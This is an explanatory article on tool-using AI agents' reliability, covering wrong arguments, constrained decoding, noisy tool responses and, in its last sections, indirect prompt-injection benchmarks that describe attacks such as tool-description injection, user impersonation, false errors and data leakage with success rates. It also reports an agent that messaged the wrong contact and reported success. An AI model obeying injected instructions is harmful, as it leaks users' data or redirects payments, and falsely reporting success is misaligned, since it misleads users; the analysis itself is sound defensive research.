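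### Weak reasoning or no warning

Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to the skills involved. Using the prescribed parameters requires following instructions, which improves with model size. Getting a value right requires reasoning, which they think improves much less.

A simpler explanation is that wrong parameter names and missing required arguments normally produce an error message, while wrong values often don't. A larger model may be better at acting on error messages, but that doesn't help when there isn't one. This fits five of the six open models, which lost more to wrong values than to wrong names.

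It doesn't fit the GPT models, all of which lost slightly less to wrong values than to wrong names. They were somehow able to notice the altered value, or to repeat the call anyway. Reasoning ability doesn't explain the pattern well either. Qwen2.5-72B generally beats GPT-3.5-Turbo at mathematics and coding, yet it lost 13.0 points to wrong values, compared with 3.7 for GPT-3.5-Turbo.

The two explanations also overlap, because an agent that gets no warning has to compare its call with the request, which is a form of reasoning. The paper reports only totals, but splitting the wrong-value cases by whether the tool returned an error could separate the explanations. Random changes must have produced both kinds of case, since a scrambled date causes an error and a neighbouring date doesn't. If the losses came almost entirely from cases without an error, the missing warning would be the main cause.

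The lack of a warning is the more useful explanation for developers, because they can add checks and error messages more easily than they can improve the agent's reasoning.

### How constrained decoding works

The strictest check on arguments happens while the model writes them. A model can normally choose any token next, including one that makes the call invalid. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company prevents this. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what can follow what. After each token, it uses the grammar to find which tokens are valid next and sets the probability of all others to zero.

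If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and the mask m(t) is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other, the model draws from

p′(t) = m(t) p(t) / Σᵤ m(u) p(u)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the same procedure and notes that it requires no changes to the model or the prompt.

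Suppose each possible value is one token, and for `base` the model gives EUR a probability of 0.50, USD 0.30 and "euro" 0.20. The schema doesn't allow "euro", so the mask removes it.

p′(EUR) = 0.50 / 0.80 = 0.625

p′(USD) = 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375

Both the right and the wrong answer become more likely. Previously, a fifth of the calls would have failed with an error message. Now every call runs, and the share with the wrong currency rises from 30% to 37.5%.

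Constrained decoding can guarantee the form of the arguments. On OpenAI's own test of complex schemas, a version of GPT-4o scored 93% through training alone and 100% with constrained decoding, while an older GPT-4 scored below 40%. The guarantee did not cover refusals, answers cut off by a length limit, or several calls made at once. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* gives the example of a booking tool that needs a whole number of passengers. In strict mode the tool receives the number 2, where the model might otherwise send "two" or the text "2". OpenAI warns in its announcement that the values can still be wrong.

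### Valid calls that are still wrong

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) measured separately whether models' calls were valid and whether they were correct, using simple calls from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid JSON every time, and constraining them to the schema left their shares of correct calls at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the constraint raised valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but correct calls only from 52.0% to 57.5%.

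With 40 items and five runs per model, Qwen3-8B's gain amounts to 31 more valid calls and 11 more correct ones. If the other calls stayed as they were, about 20 went from malformed to valid but wrong, which would mean the constraint turned more malformed calls into silent errors than into correct calls. This is only an inference, because Verma doesn't report what happened to individual calls. The samples are also small and come from a self-published book.

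The gain can be larger when a model often breaks the format. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) adapted the technique to models that fill in many positions at once instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, Dream-7B, improved from 63.9% to 71.5% on part of the same leaderboard, and from 22.3% to 69.0% when it sampled its output at random. With the technique, every call was guaranteed to fit the schema, but more than a quarter of the answers were still wrong.

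A constraint can also rule out the right answer. If the output has to be one of ten tool names, the model can't decline to call a tool, as *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025), restricting the output to valid names raised Qwen2.5-7B's tool-selection accuracy on one benchmark from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another benchmark, which includes requests that no tool fits, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though the list included a "none" option.

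A developer who imposes a schema on the agent's final answer can prevent it from calling tools. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) traces missing tool calls in open models to a mask that blocked the tokens needed to start a call. The model then produced a well-formed answer without using the tool, and the developer got no indication of the cause.

### Prose, schemas and error messages

A schema might also help simply because the model reads it. In *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) compared three ways of presenting the same tools: a prose description, a JSON schema, and a JSON schema with detailed error messages that identify the faulty field. They generated all three versions of each tool from a single specification, so no version contained more information than another. The model wrote its calls freely, and software then checked them.

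The tasks involved finding faults in a simulated software system from its logs, settings and code. An agent had 3, 5, 8 or 12 steps to complete a task. The pilot tested only one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which is tiny by current standards, on eight tasks with three random seeds. Excluding 12 runs that timed out left 276. The figures are averages per run.

| Presentation | Invalid calls | Valid calls that failed when run | Valid calls that didn't help the task | Tasks completed |
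|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 5.39 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0% |
| Schema | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0% |
| Schema with detailed errors | 3.72 | 0.00 | 3.03 | 0% |

The schema reduced invalid calls by almost a third, but unhelpful calls more than tripled. Only a valid call could count as unhelpful, and there were more valid calls with the schema, so the increase doesn't show that the model's judgment got worse. Invalid and unhelpful calls together came to 6.75 per run with a schema and at most 6.86 with prose, out of an average limit of seven steps. The model wasted nearly every step in all three conditions, and the schema mostly shifted the waste from invalid calls to unhelpful ones.

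The detailed error messages made no measurable difference. But the model never completed a task, so we can't tell from this experiment whether better messages help with completion. Sigdel and Baral limit their claims to this model and setup. The different seeds may not add much evidence, because the model ran with deterministic settings.

Two failures from *Butterfly Effects* suggest why an error message may not be enough to correct a wrong argument. When a search tool rejected the region "world", the model tried "COUNTRY" and then "US", and gave up. In the dark-matter case, the tool returned an error about an incorrect ID format. The model wrote that it would keep only the valid IDs, but sent the same four again. Neither error message included a value that would have worked.

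### What a check would need to know

Developers can also check a call after the model has written it. *Try, Check and Retry* (2026) describes a validator that confirms that the tool exists, the parameter names match, the required parameters are present, and the values have the right data types. Constrained decoding enforces largely the same rules. Code inside the tool can check more, because it has access to the calendar and the shop's records.

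| Wrong argument | Strict schema | Check inside the tool |
|---|---|---|
| `day` instead of `date` | Prevents it | Not needed |
| "euro" instead of EUR | Prevents it | Not needed |
| 31 February 2026 | Allows it, because it fits the pattern | Can reject a day that doesn't exist |
| A date in the future | Allows it | Can reject it |
| Another customer's order number | Allows it | Can reject it if the software knows who the customer is |
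| 3 February instead of 2 March | Allows it | Allows it |
| EUR and USD swapped | Allows it | Allows it |

The errors in the last two rows go undetected because the rate service has no access to the order record. A check would need that record to catch them, and software that has it doesn't need the model to supply the date or the original currency.

The shop could therefore replace both calls with a single tool, `refund_order(order_id, currency)`, which looks up the price, the currency and the day of purchase and calculates the amount itself. The agent could still enter the wrong order or ask for pounds, but it could no longer swap the currencies or use the wrong date. This works for a shop that handles many similar refunds, but it's less practical for an agent with a general set of tools, because its developers can't predict which values belong together.

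## Tool responses that are missing, malformed or false

An agent can choose the right tool, send the right arguments and still get a bad response. Suppose it correctly calls `get_exchange_rate("EUR", "USD", "2026-03-02")`. Even without an attacker, the service may be down, return only part of the record, or return the rate for another day.

### What the agent can still know

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) sorts tool faults into loud and silent ones. Sorting them instead by how much the agent can still work out from the response helps in deciding what it should do next.

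| Fault | Example response | What the agent can still know | What a careful agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No result | "Error: request timed out" | That it has no rate | Tries again, then tries another source, then withholds the refund and explains why |
| Partial result | `{"base": "EUR", "quote": "USD"}` | That the rate is missing | Requests the rate again or elsewhere, and doesn't fill it in from memory |
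| Right value in a new format | `{"pair": "EUR/USD", "px": "1.1000", "day": "02-Mar-2026"}` | The rate, if it interprets the new fields correctly | Checks the direction and the day, then uses 1.10 |
| Stale or wrong value | `{"rate": 1.09}`, the previous Friday's rate from a cache | Nothing that reveals the fault | Compares the rate with a second source before sending money |
| Irrelevant bulk | The right rate among 40 others, an advertisement and server logs | The rate, if it finds it | Picks the entry that matches both currencies and the day |

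A partial result and a stale value may both arrive without an error message. The agent can notice that a rate is missing but not that 1.09 is Friday's rate, so the customer gets $87.20 instead of $88.00. If the service returned the date with the rate, the agent could catch the stale value. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools return this kind of information, including where a value came from and how recent it is.

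The right next step also depends on whether a retry would hit the same fault. In the test suite of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, but a retry after a malformed or partial response brings back the same fault. The researchers chose these settings rather than measuring real services, but the settings are plausible because an overloaded server often recovers within seconds, while a bug in the code that writes the response doesn't. *Bench2Robust* (2026) accordingly lets an agent retry the call, switch to another tool, or stop and escalate once no workable path remains.

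After a timeout on `issue_refund`, the agent knows even less. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes timeouts that occur after the server has started or finished the action. The agent knows only that it has no confirmation, so it should check whether the refund exists before sending another. That check can give an outdated result, because some systems return the old state for a while after a change. An action with several parts can also fail halfway and still return HTTP 200, the web's code for success.

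### Noise modelled on real use

AgentNoiseBench, the framework behind the stability-gated success measure, is one of the broadest tests of such faults. Wang and colleagues used manual annotation and frequency counts on logs of people using agents to find problems that were both common and harmful. They chose five kinds of user noise and five of tool noise. User noise covers ambiguous, contradictory or redundant instructions, changes of topic, and questions that probe the agent's limits. The paper illustrates tool noise with an airline tool that should return a reservation in economy with one bag.

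| Tool noise | What the airline tool returns |
|---|---|
| Execution failure | An error message that the service is unavailable |
| Incomplete response | A record that omits the cabin class and breaks off before the closing bracket |
| Erroneous output | A first-class reservation with three bags |
| Misleading signal | One bag, with a note that passengers on similar routes can often bring extra bags for free |
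| Redundant information | One bag, among timestamps, a log number and debugging data |

A language model writes the noise. The researchers tuned its instructions to do as much damage as possible to a reference agent, OpenAI's o3, without making the task impossible:

θ* = arg max L(A, G(x; θ)), subject to solvable(G(x; θ)) = 1

Here x is a user message or tool response, G is the model that rewrites it, θ is the set of instructions G follows, A is the reference agent, and L is how far A's performance falls. The researchers revised θ repeatedly, then used the final version, unchanged, for every agent.

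The solvability condition is meant to ensure that the agent can recover from the noise. For example, if the tool reports three bags instead of one, the agent needs another way to find the true number, such as repeating the call.

Under tool noise, o3 lost a smaller share of its success on τ²-bench than any other model, even though the noise was tuned against o3. Its success rate fell by 19%, from 0.70 to 0.57.

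### Results for 24 models

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models by their own count, and ran hybrid models both with and without "thinking", in which a model writes out its reasoning before it acts. They used a quarter of the tasks from each of τ²-bench and VitaBench, whose tasks include deliveries and in-store services. They also used 500 questions sampled from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, which require searching several documents. These questions involve no conversation with a user, so the researchers added only tool noise. Each agent attempted every task four times.

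The average relative drop, (S₀ − Sₚ) / S₀, was 20.8%. It was 24.1% on VitaBench, 21.2% on τ²-bench and 16.8% on search. The following success rates are from τ²-bench, for models with thinking.

| Model | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
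| o3 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

GPT-5.2's score fell by 20 percentage points with tool noise and by 9 with user noise. Qwen3-Max had the highest score without noise, but scored lower than GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 when the tools were noisy.

The overall average hides a large difference between tool noise and user noise on τ²-bench. Averaged over every row of the study's main table, success on that benchmark fell by about 34% with tool noise and 11% with user noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can repair a badly worded request from its knowledge of language, but can't reconstruct a fact that only the tool had. This fits the refund example, where a model can easily guess what "teh euro rate" means but can't deduce the rate on 2 March. But they didn't match the two kinds of noise for strength, and they mention that the simulated user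 is hard to control, so part of the gap could be due to milder user noise.

### Noise in the middle of a task

Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise occurred and found that, for most models, noise in the middle of a trajectory did more damage than noise near the beginning or end. They suggest that an agent is cautious at first because it knows little, makes firmer decisions and accepts faulty responses more readily in the middle, and has few choices left at the end.

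The timing effect comes from a controlled comparison, but this explanation for it is a conjecture. The effect may instead arise because the middle of a task contains the most important lookups. In the refund task, for example, the agent looks up the exchange rate after the order details and before the payment, and every later step depends on it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to move the same lookup to different points in the task.

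The study's analysis of entropy is correlational, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible continuations:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 1 bit when it gives two tokens a probability of one half each. The researchers tracked entropy at each step in 50 trajectories across six scenarios. Without noise, it fell as the agent approached a solution. User noise raised it at the first step, while tool noise kept it relatively high from the middle of the task onwards. This shows that noise is associated with model uncertainty, but not that the uncertainty causes the failures. An agent that has correctly noticed a suspicious exchange rate might also be uncertain about what to do next.

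### Does reasoning help?

Wang and colleagues found a pattern in the trajectories of thinking models that they call rationalising the noise. The model treats a misleading detail as an important clue and builds an argument around it. For instance, an agent that receives a rate of 11.0 might invent a currency reform to explain it. The researchers attribute this to training data from which developers had removed most of the noise. They didn't test that explanation, which would require comparing models trained on clean and noisy data.

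They also report that thinking models were less robust than others in most scenarios, but the results in their main table are more mixed. The figures below are relative drops in average score under tool noise, calculated from that table.

| Benchmark | Models with thinking | Models without thinking |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 31% | 38% |
| VitaBench | 20% | 26% |
| Search | 22% | 18% |

The two groups contain different models, so the comparison is rough. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers tested both ways, also lost less on τ²-bench with thinking (22%) than without it (32%). Thinking models may well rationalise noise sometimes, but these results don't show that thinking makes agents less stable overall.

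### Outages and incomplete responses

Execution failures reduced success the most of the five kinds of tool noise, to an average of 0.31. The averages on τ²-bench's retail tasks for the 16 models with detailed results are as follows.

| Tool noise | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 72.0% |
| Redundant information | 64.8% |
| Misleading signal | 51.9% |
| Erroneous output | 47.7% |
| Incomplete response | 38.8% |
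| Execution failure | 31.7% |

Agents did worse after an explicit error message than after a wrong value. An error message alerts the agent to a problem but doesn't supply the missing data. A wrong value may affect a detail that the task doesn't need, in which case the agent can succeed without noticing it.

Wang and colleagues describe redundant and incomplete responses as relatively mild. The retail results and some of the in-store results contradict this for incomplete responses. In the in-store tests, GPT-4.1 fell from 59% to 13% with incomplete responses but only to 41% with execution failures. The detailed tables also contain what look like copying errors. In the in-store table, every model has the same score with redundant information as without noise, and in one of the search tables three models have identical results throughout. The results for individual kinds of noise therefore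 deserve less weight than the overall drop.

### Lost evidence and changed formats

ToolRobustBench offers a more controlled comparison of response faults. Its two most damaging perturbation families, tool output and runtime environment, contain seven subtypes.

| Family | Subtype | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Structure noise | Fields have new names, a new order or different nesting |
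| Output | Evidence loss | Fields or supporting details are missing |
| Output | Corruption | Some values are stale, wrong or in another unit |
| Output | Competing evidence | The response includes alternative answers or misleading notes |
| Runtime | Availability failure | The service is down or times out partway through |
| Runtime | Variability | Several attempts return conflicting or outdated fragments |
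| Runtime | Feedback quality | The error message is vague or gives the wrong cause |

Evidence loss was the hardest of all, with an average success rate of 0.142. Structure noise came next at 0.460, which is surprising because the right value is still in the response. The family average implies that corruption and competing evidence together averaged about 0.61, so agents coped better with wrong or rival values than with renamed fields. Scoring could be part of the reason, since an agent that understood the response but copied its new field names might still fail to return the expected result.

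The severity of the fault had a large effect. These are averages over the seven models.

| Family | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.620 | 0.528 | 0.216 |
| Runtime | 0.954 | 0.603 | 0.506 |

Only one of the seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better with heavy runtime faults (0.556) than with medium ones (0.431). Zheng and colleagues point out that a complete, explicit failure can be easier to classify than a mixture of old and partial results.

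### Was the answer still recoverable?

A success rate of 0.142 would mean little if the tasks could not be answered from the remaining evidence, so Zheng and colleagues checked this in two ways. The human annotator mentioned earlier reviewed 60 responses with lost evidence, 20 at each severity, and judged whether the original answer was fully, partly or not recoverable. The researchers also counted the tasks that at least one of their seven models solved.

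| Severity | Fully or partly recoverable, according to the annotator | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 20 of 20 (100%) | 23 of 48 (47.9%) |
| Medium | 14 of 20 (70%) | 25 of 48 (52.1%) |
| Heavy | 7 of 20 (35%) | 1 of 48 (2.1%) |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on these tasks, solving 27.8% of them. It alone solved 21 of the 49 tasks that any model solved. Zheng and colleagues compare its 27.8% with the annotator's overall rate of 68.3% and conclude that models are worse than people at recovering evidence. The light cases give this conclusion some support, because the annotator found all of them at least partly recoverable and the models together solved fewer than half.

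But the two percentages measure different things, because the annotator only had to judge whether the answer was at least partly recoverable, while the models had to produce it exactly. For example, if a response keeps the currencies and the date but loses the exchange rate, an annotator might reasonably call the answer partly recoverable, but the agent still can't calculate the refund.

In the heavy cases, it is often better for the agent not to answer. The benchmark scores evidence-loss cases against the original result, so an agent that correctly declined to guess would fail, just like one that made up a rate.

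For runtime faults, the benchmark also scores the agent's judgment of what happened. The share of correct judgments, averaged over the models, was as follows.

| Judgment | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether to retry | 0.949 |
| What type of failure occurred | 0.917 |
| Whether the call succeeded, partly succeeded or failed | 0.783 |
| Which result to keep | 0.738 |

Agents were thus much better at recognising that a call was worth repeating than at deciding which result to trust. Suppose the first request for an exchange rate returns a cached 1.09 before timing out, and a second returns a fresh 1.10. The agent may correctly classify the timeout and still refund the customer at 1.09. However, the test measures stated judgments within a single call, and an agent that correctly labels a failure as retryable won't necessarily retry the call in a longer task.

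### Advertisements and notices

Irrelevant material did little damage in AgentNoiseBench, where it consisted of details such as timestamps and log numbers. It did much more damage in *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026), a study by researchers at Amazon and three universities, where it often looked like a real answer. For example, a request for Amazon's share price returns Apple's price first, marked as sponsored.

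The WildAGTEval benchmark simulates a home assistant with 86 functions for tasks such as shopping, messaging and controlling lights. It covers eight kinds of complexity, four of which concern the documentation and the rules for making calls: unusual formats, functions with similar names, required sequences of calls, and missing details such as units. The other four concern the response: notices that accompany a successful result, irrelevant content, errors that come with a hint about a workaround, and complete system failures. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rate how likely each complexity was to arise in each function, then write realistic scenarios for the most likely pairs of function and complexity. The 60 scenarios are therefore based on a model's estimates of which faults are likely in real use, whereas AgentNoiseBench's categories came from logs.

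Ten models attempted 50 of the benchmark's 300 conversations. In the main test, each conversation had a correct history up to the call being tested, so earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result. A turn counted as correct if the agent made exactly the calls that directly fulfilled the user's request, not counting supporting lookups.

| Complexity | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it | Drop in points |
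|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual formats | 66.3% | 58.5% | 7.8 |
| Similar functions | 48.0% | 43.4% | 4.6 |
| Notices in responses | 75.3% | 73.4% | 1.9 |
| Irrelevant content in responses | 59.8% | 47.0% | 12.8 |

Irrelevant content was the hardest of these four, lowering accuracy by 12.8 points. The paper reports this as a 27.3% drop because it divides by the lower score. Divided by the accuracy without irrelevant content, the drop is about 21%. The 2.48% reported for notices is small by either calculation.

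Irrelevant content in a tool response can cause an error a turn later. In one example, a user asked for recipes that take under 20 minutes, and the tool returned search results mixed with sponsored recipes. The agent listed eight recipes, with lamb biryani fifth and sweet and sour pork seventh. When the user asked for the fifth and seventh, the agent fetched two sponsored recipes instead. The biryani and the pork were both genuine search results with their own identifiers, but the agent had to match its numbered list to the tool's longer list, which the user couldn't see.

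Notices had a small effect on average but could do more harm in particular tasks. In one case, the tool's response to setting a temperature also advertised a function for adjusting brightness. When the user later asked for a dimmer light, agents were more likely to call that function without first switching on the light, a step the instructions required. In conversations with this tool, Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy with thinking fell from 50.0% to 12.5%. Judging by these percentages, the sample was probably about eight conversations, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

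In a second test, the researchers combined several complexities and kept each agent's own calls in the history. Accuracy fell by 34.3% on average and by 63.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the worst affected. If the paper calculated these drops the same way as the 27.3%, they are about 26% and 39% of the starting accuracy.

### Errors with a workaround

WildAGTEval separately scores how agents react to complete system failures, where the right response is to report the problem, and to errors that hint at a workaround. Another model, Claude 4 Opus, compared each reaction with a reference answer and scored it from 1 to 5. Seven models averaged 3.72 for system failures but only 2.77 for errors that hinted at a workaround.

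Some agents did neither and changed the task instead. When a user asked an agent to text the last person who had messaged them, the message lookup failed with a hint that only recent history was available. The agent could have requested fewer messages, but it picked John Hill because he came first in the contacts, sent him a message and reported success. The paper calls such cases occasional but doesn't count them.

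An agent can score lower for workarounds without having been careless. In the weather scenario, the forecast is unavailable for the user's city but available for other regions. The scoring instructions give top marks for trying nearby cities systematically, and only 3 points for asking the user which alternative they prefer. A forecast for the next town may be useful to a traveller, but an agent that took the same approach to exchange rates would use the rate for a nearby day and refund the customer the wrong amount.

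## Tool responses that carry hostile instructions

The faulty responses described so far were accidents, but an attacker can also write a response to control the agent. Suppose the rate service returns the correct rate of 1.10, followed by a sentence telling the agent to refund a different order first. If the agent obeys, it pays a stranger. This is an indirect prompt injection, an attack that places hostile instructions in content an agent reads while it works. In a direct injection, the hostile text arrives through the chat. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run computer networks, lists documents, web pages, support tickets, logs and tool outputs among the places where indirect injections can be hidden.

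### Why a model can mistake data for a command

An ordinary program would take the number from the `rate` field and ignore the rest of the response, because its instructions are in its code. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one sequence of text. The software labels each part of the context as coming from the developer, the user or a tool, but these labels are also part of that text. The model has to infer from the labels and the wording where an instruction came from and whether to follow it.

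An agent can't simply ignore every instruction in a tool response, because many are useful, such as a request for a missing parameter in an error message or a hint about a workaround. An agent that ignored these would be safer from attackers but much worse at recovering from ordinary failures.

*NetInjectBench* describes two 2024 benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, as influential environments for testing tool-using agents against hostile instructions in tool responses. Researchers still use AgentDojo, which consists of everyday agent tasks. Xiong and colleagues point out that AgentDojo's attacks only try to override the user's instructions, so they added two other kinds of attack.

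### Three attacks on nine models

Xiong and colleagues tested three kinds of attack. Information leakage is meant to extract the user's personal details, instruction override to replace the user's task with an unrelated general-knowledge question, and forced output to change the form or wording of the answer. The researchers wrote 12 hostile texts, five for leakage, three for override and four for forced output. For the leakage test, they put made-up personal details after the user's request and gave the agent a function for sending messages. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each attack had worked. "Drop" is the loss in task completion, in percentage points.

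| Model | Leakage success | Drop | Override success | Drop | Forced output success | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 2.4 | 26.0% | 28.8 | 34.7% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.5% | 0.6 | 9.5% | 10.1 | 21.8% | 2.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 83.2% | 6.2 | 13.0% | 14.4 | 18.0% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 93.7% | 5.8 | 40.5% | 31.2 | 28.3% | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 77.8% | 1.4 | 16.0% | 7.8 | 37.0% | 0.2 |
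| Llama-3.1, 8B | 98.8% | 10.1 | 37.0% | 42.8 | 9.7% | 6.2 |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 89.7% | 12.9 | 31.5% | 32.1 | 16.2% | 3.9 |
| InternLM2.5, 7B | 85.2% | 6.4 | 51.2% | 46.2 | 7.2% | 5.0 |
| InternLM2.5, 20B | 82.3% | 0.4 | 26.7% | 15.3 | 9.5% | 4.7 |

(The drops here are recalculated from the paper's completion rates, because three of its printed drops don't match them.)

GPT-4o leaked the user's details in 86.0% of cases, but its completion rate fell by only 2.4 points. The leakage texts told the agent to continue the user's task afterwards, so a successful attack barely changed the result. Override attacks succeeded in only 26.0% of cases but lowered the completion rate by 28.8 points, because the agent abandoned the user's task.

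For five of the nine models, the override attack lowered the score by slightly more points than the attack's success rate. The judge counted an attack as successful only if the agent correctly answered the attacker's question, so some agents may have dropped the user's task without completing the attacker's.

The leakage rates are probably close to a worst case, because the details were already in the agent's context and the attack text named the function to use. But the setup is plausible, since many real agents can read a customer's address and send email.

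### Does better instruction-following cause the problem?

Forced output succeeded more often on the larger model in all three open families, with the success rate rising from 28.3% to 37.0% for Qwen2.5, from 9.7% to 16.2% for Llama-3.1, and from 7.2% to 9.5% for InternLM2.5. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to larger models following instructions better, and to the fact that a demand to format an answer a certain way looks like a request a user might make.

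This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. If size had no effect, all three pairs would still rise by chance one time in eight, and the InternLM2.5 difference amounts to about five of the 200 cases. The model families also differ more than the sizes do. For example, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters obeyed these demands more often than Llama-3.1 with 70 billion.

The scoring method may explain part of why larger models appeared more vulnerable. Two of the four forced-output texts ask for features that a good answer might include anyway: numbered steps and an example or analogy. The judge checked whether the output had the requested form, not whether the attack caused it. If larger models tend to write fuller, more structured answers, they would score as more vulnerable even when they ignored the attack. Scoring answers from unattacked agents in the same way would show the size of this effect,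 but the paper doesn't report such a test.

The researchers also did not measure how well each model follows instructions. Leakage and override texts are also instructions, yet both succeeded less often on the larger model in every family. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better aligned with human values, which helps them resist obvious attacks. Together, the instruction-following and alignment explanations could account for either a rise or a fall in attack success as model size increases. A fairer test would word the same demand in an obvious and a disguised way, and compare models with known instruction-following scores.

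### Attacks at every stage of a call

A malicious tool can attack before it returns anything, because the agent also reads its name, description and schema. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with real tools running over the Model Context Protocol. It altered 304 working tools to make 405 malicious ones, then combined these with 65 user tasks and six attacker goals to get 2,000 test cases. Software judged whether each attack had worked by checking what had changed in the agent's workspace, such as whether a file still had its original contents, which is more reliable than asking a language model to judge.

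The benchmark has 12 attack types, five of which use a single method.

| Stage | Attack | How it works | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Prompt injection | The tool's description contains a hostile instruction | 20.2% |
| Invocation | Out-of-scope parameter | The schema asks for information that the tool doesn't need | 76.5% |
| Response | User impersonation | The response poses as a message from the user | 45.7% |
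| Response | False error | A made-up error demands some action before the tool will work | 39.2% |
| Response | Retrieval injection | An honest tool returns a document that an attacker has altered | 20.0% |

The other seven types combine methods, and some add three more: giving a malicious tool a name similar to a real tool's, praising the malicious tool in its description, and using one tool's response to direct the agent to another tool. Across all 12 types and ten models, attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time.

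Zhang and colleagues report that combined attacks are stronger than their parts, but this holds for only some combinations. Prompt injection in a description followed by user impersonation reached 56.1%. However, user impersonation dropped from 45.7% to 32.4% when the attacker relied on praise to get the tool chosen, and false errors dropped from 39.2% to 14.6% when the attacker relied on a similar name. In both of these cases, the agent could pick a legitimate tool and never see the hostile response.

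The 76.5% for unneeded parameters is not very worrying in the paper's example, where the extra parameter is the name of the language model, which is not very sensitive. Agents are also normally supposed to fill in every parameter in the schema. The result would be more worrying for a currency converter with a parameter for the customer's home address.

Other benchmarks cover more types of attack. *MCPSecBench* (2025) covers 17, including attacks on the client and the protocol, and *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025) covers 20.

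### Capability and vulnerability

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack, because carrying out the attacker's task also requires using tools and following instructions. Their results for the ten models follow, ordered by how many user tasks each completed under attack.

| Model | User tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 86.4% | 60.9% |
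| GPT-5 | 84.3% | 37.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 73.9% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.0% | 58.6% |
| Llama-3.3, 70B | 61.0% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 51.2% | 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1, 70B | 37.5% | 23.4% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 34.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3, 30B | 32.5% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1% | 30.3% |

The two columns have a correlation of about 0.81 in this sample, but this doesn't show that the weaker models resist attacks. The bottom four completed only about a third of the users' tasks, and they probably failed many of the attackers' tasks because they also lacked the skills for those, such as editing a file.

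GPT-5 completed nearly as many tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1, but far fewer attacks succeeded against it, so a capable model doesn't have to be easy to attack. User impersonation worked in 0.3% of cases and false errors in 1.3%. However, GPT-5 filled in the unneeded parameter in 98.8% of cases, and altered documents misled it in 30%.

To combine the two columns, Zhang and colleagues multiply the share of user tasks completed by the share of attacks that failed:

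net resilient performance = completion × (1 − attack success)

For GPT-5 this is 0.843 × (1 − 0.372) ≈ 0.53, the best of the ten. DeepSeek-V3.1 gets 0.34. The measure is useful for ranking models, but it counts an unfinished task and a successful attack as about equally bad, even though an attack that makes a shop pay a stranger may do the shop more harm.

### Where models stand in late 2026

An attacker who fails can reword the attack and try again, so one success rate isn't enough. If every attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

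P_k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack got past the model 4.7% of the time in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 38% of attacks would succeed within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured figures were 33.6% and 63%, so repeated attempts succeeded in most situations, but some withstood all 100.

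The newer Claude models do much better on a newer test. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes these rates from the system card Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5 in July.

| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
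| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

A single attack attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the test has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic developed it with Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing bodies. It replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had near-perfect scores, so results from before and after the change aren't comparable. Anthropic's role in the test is a reason for some caution about its models' lead over other companies' models.

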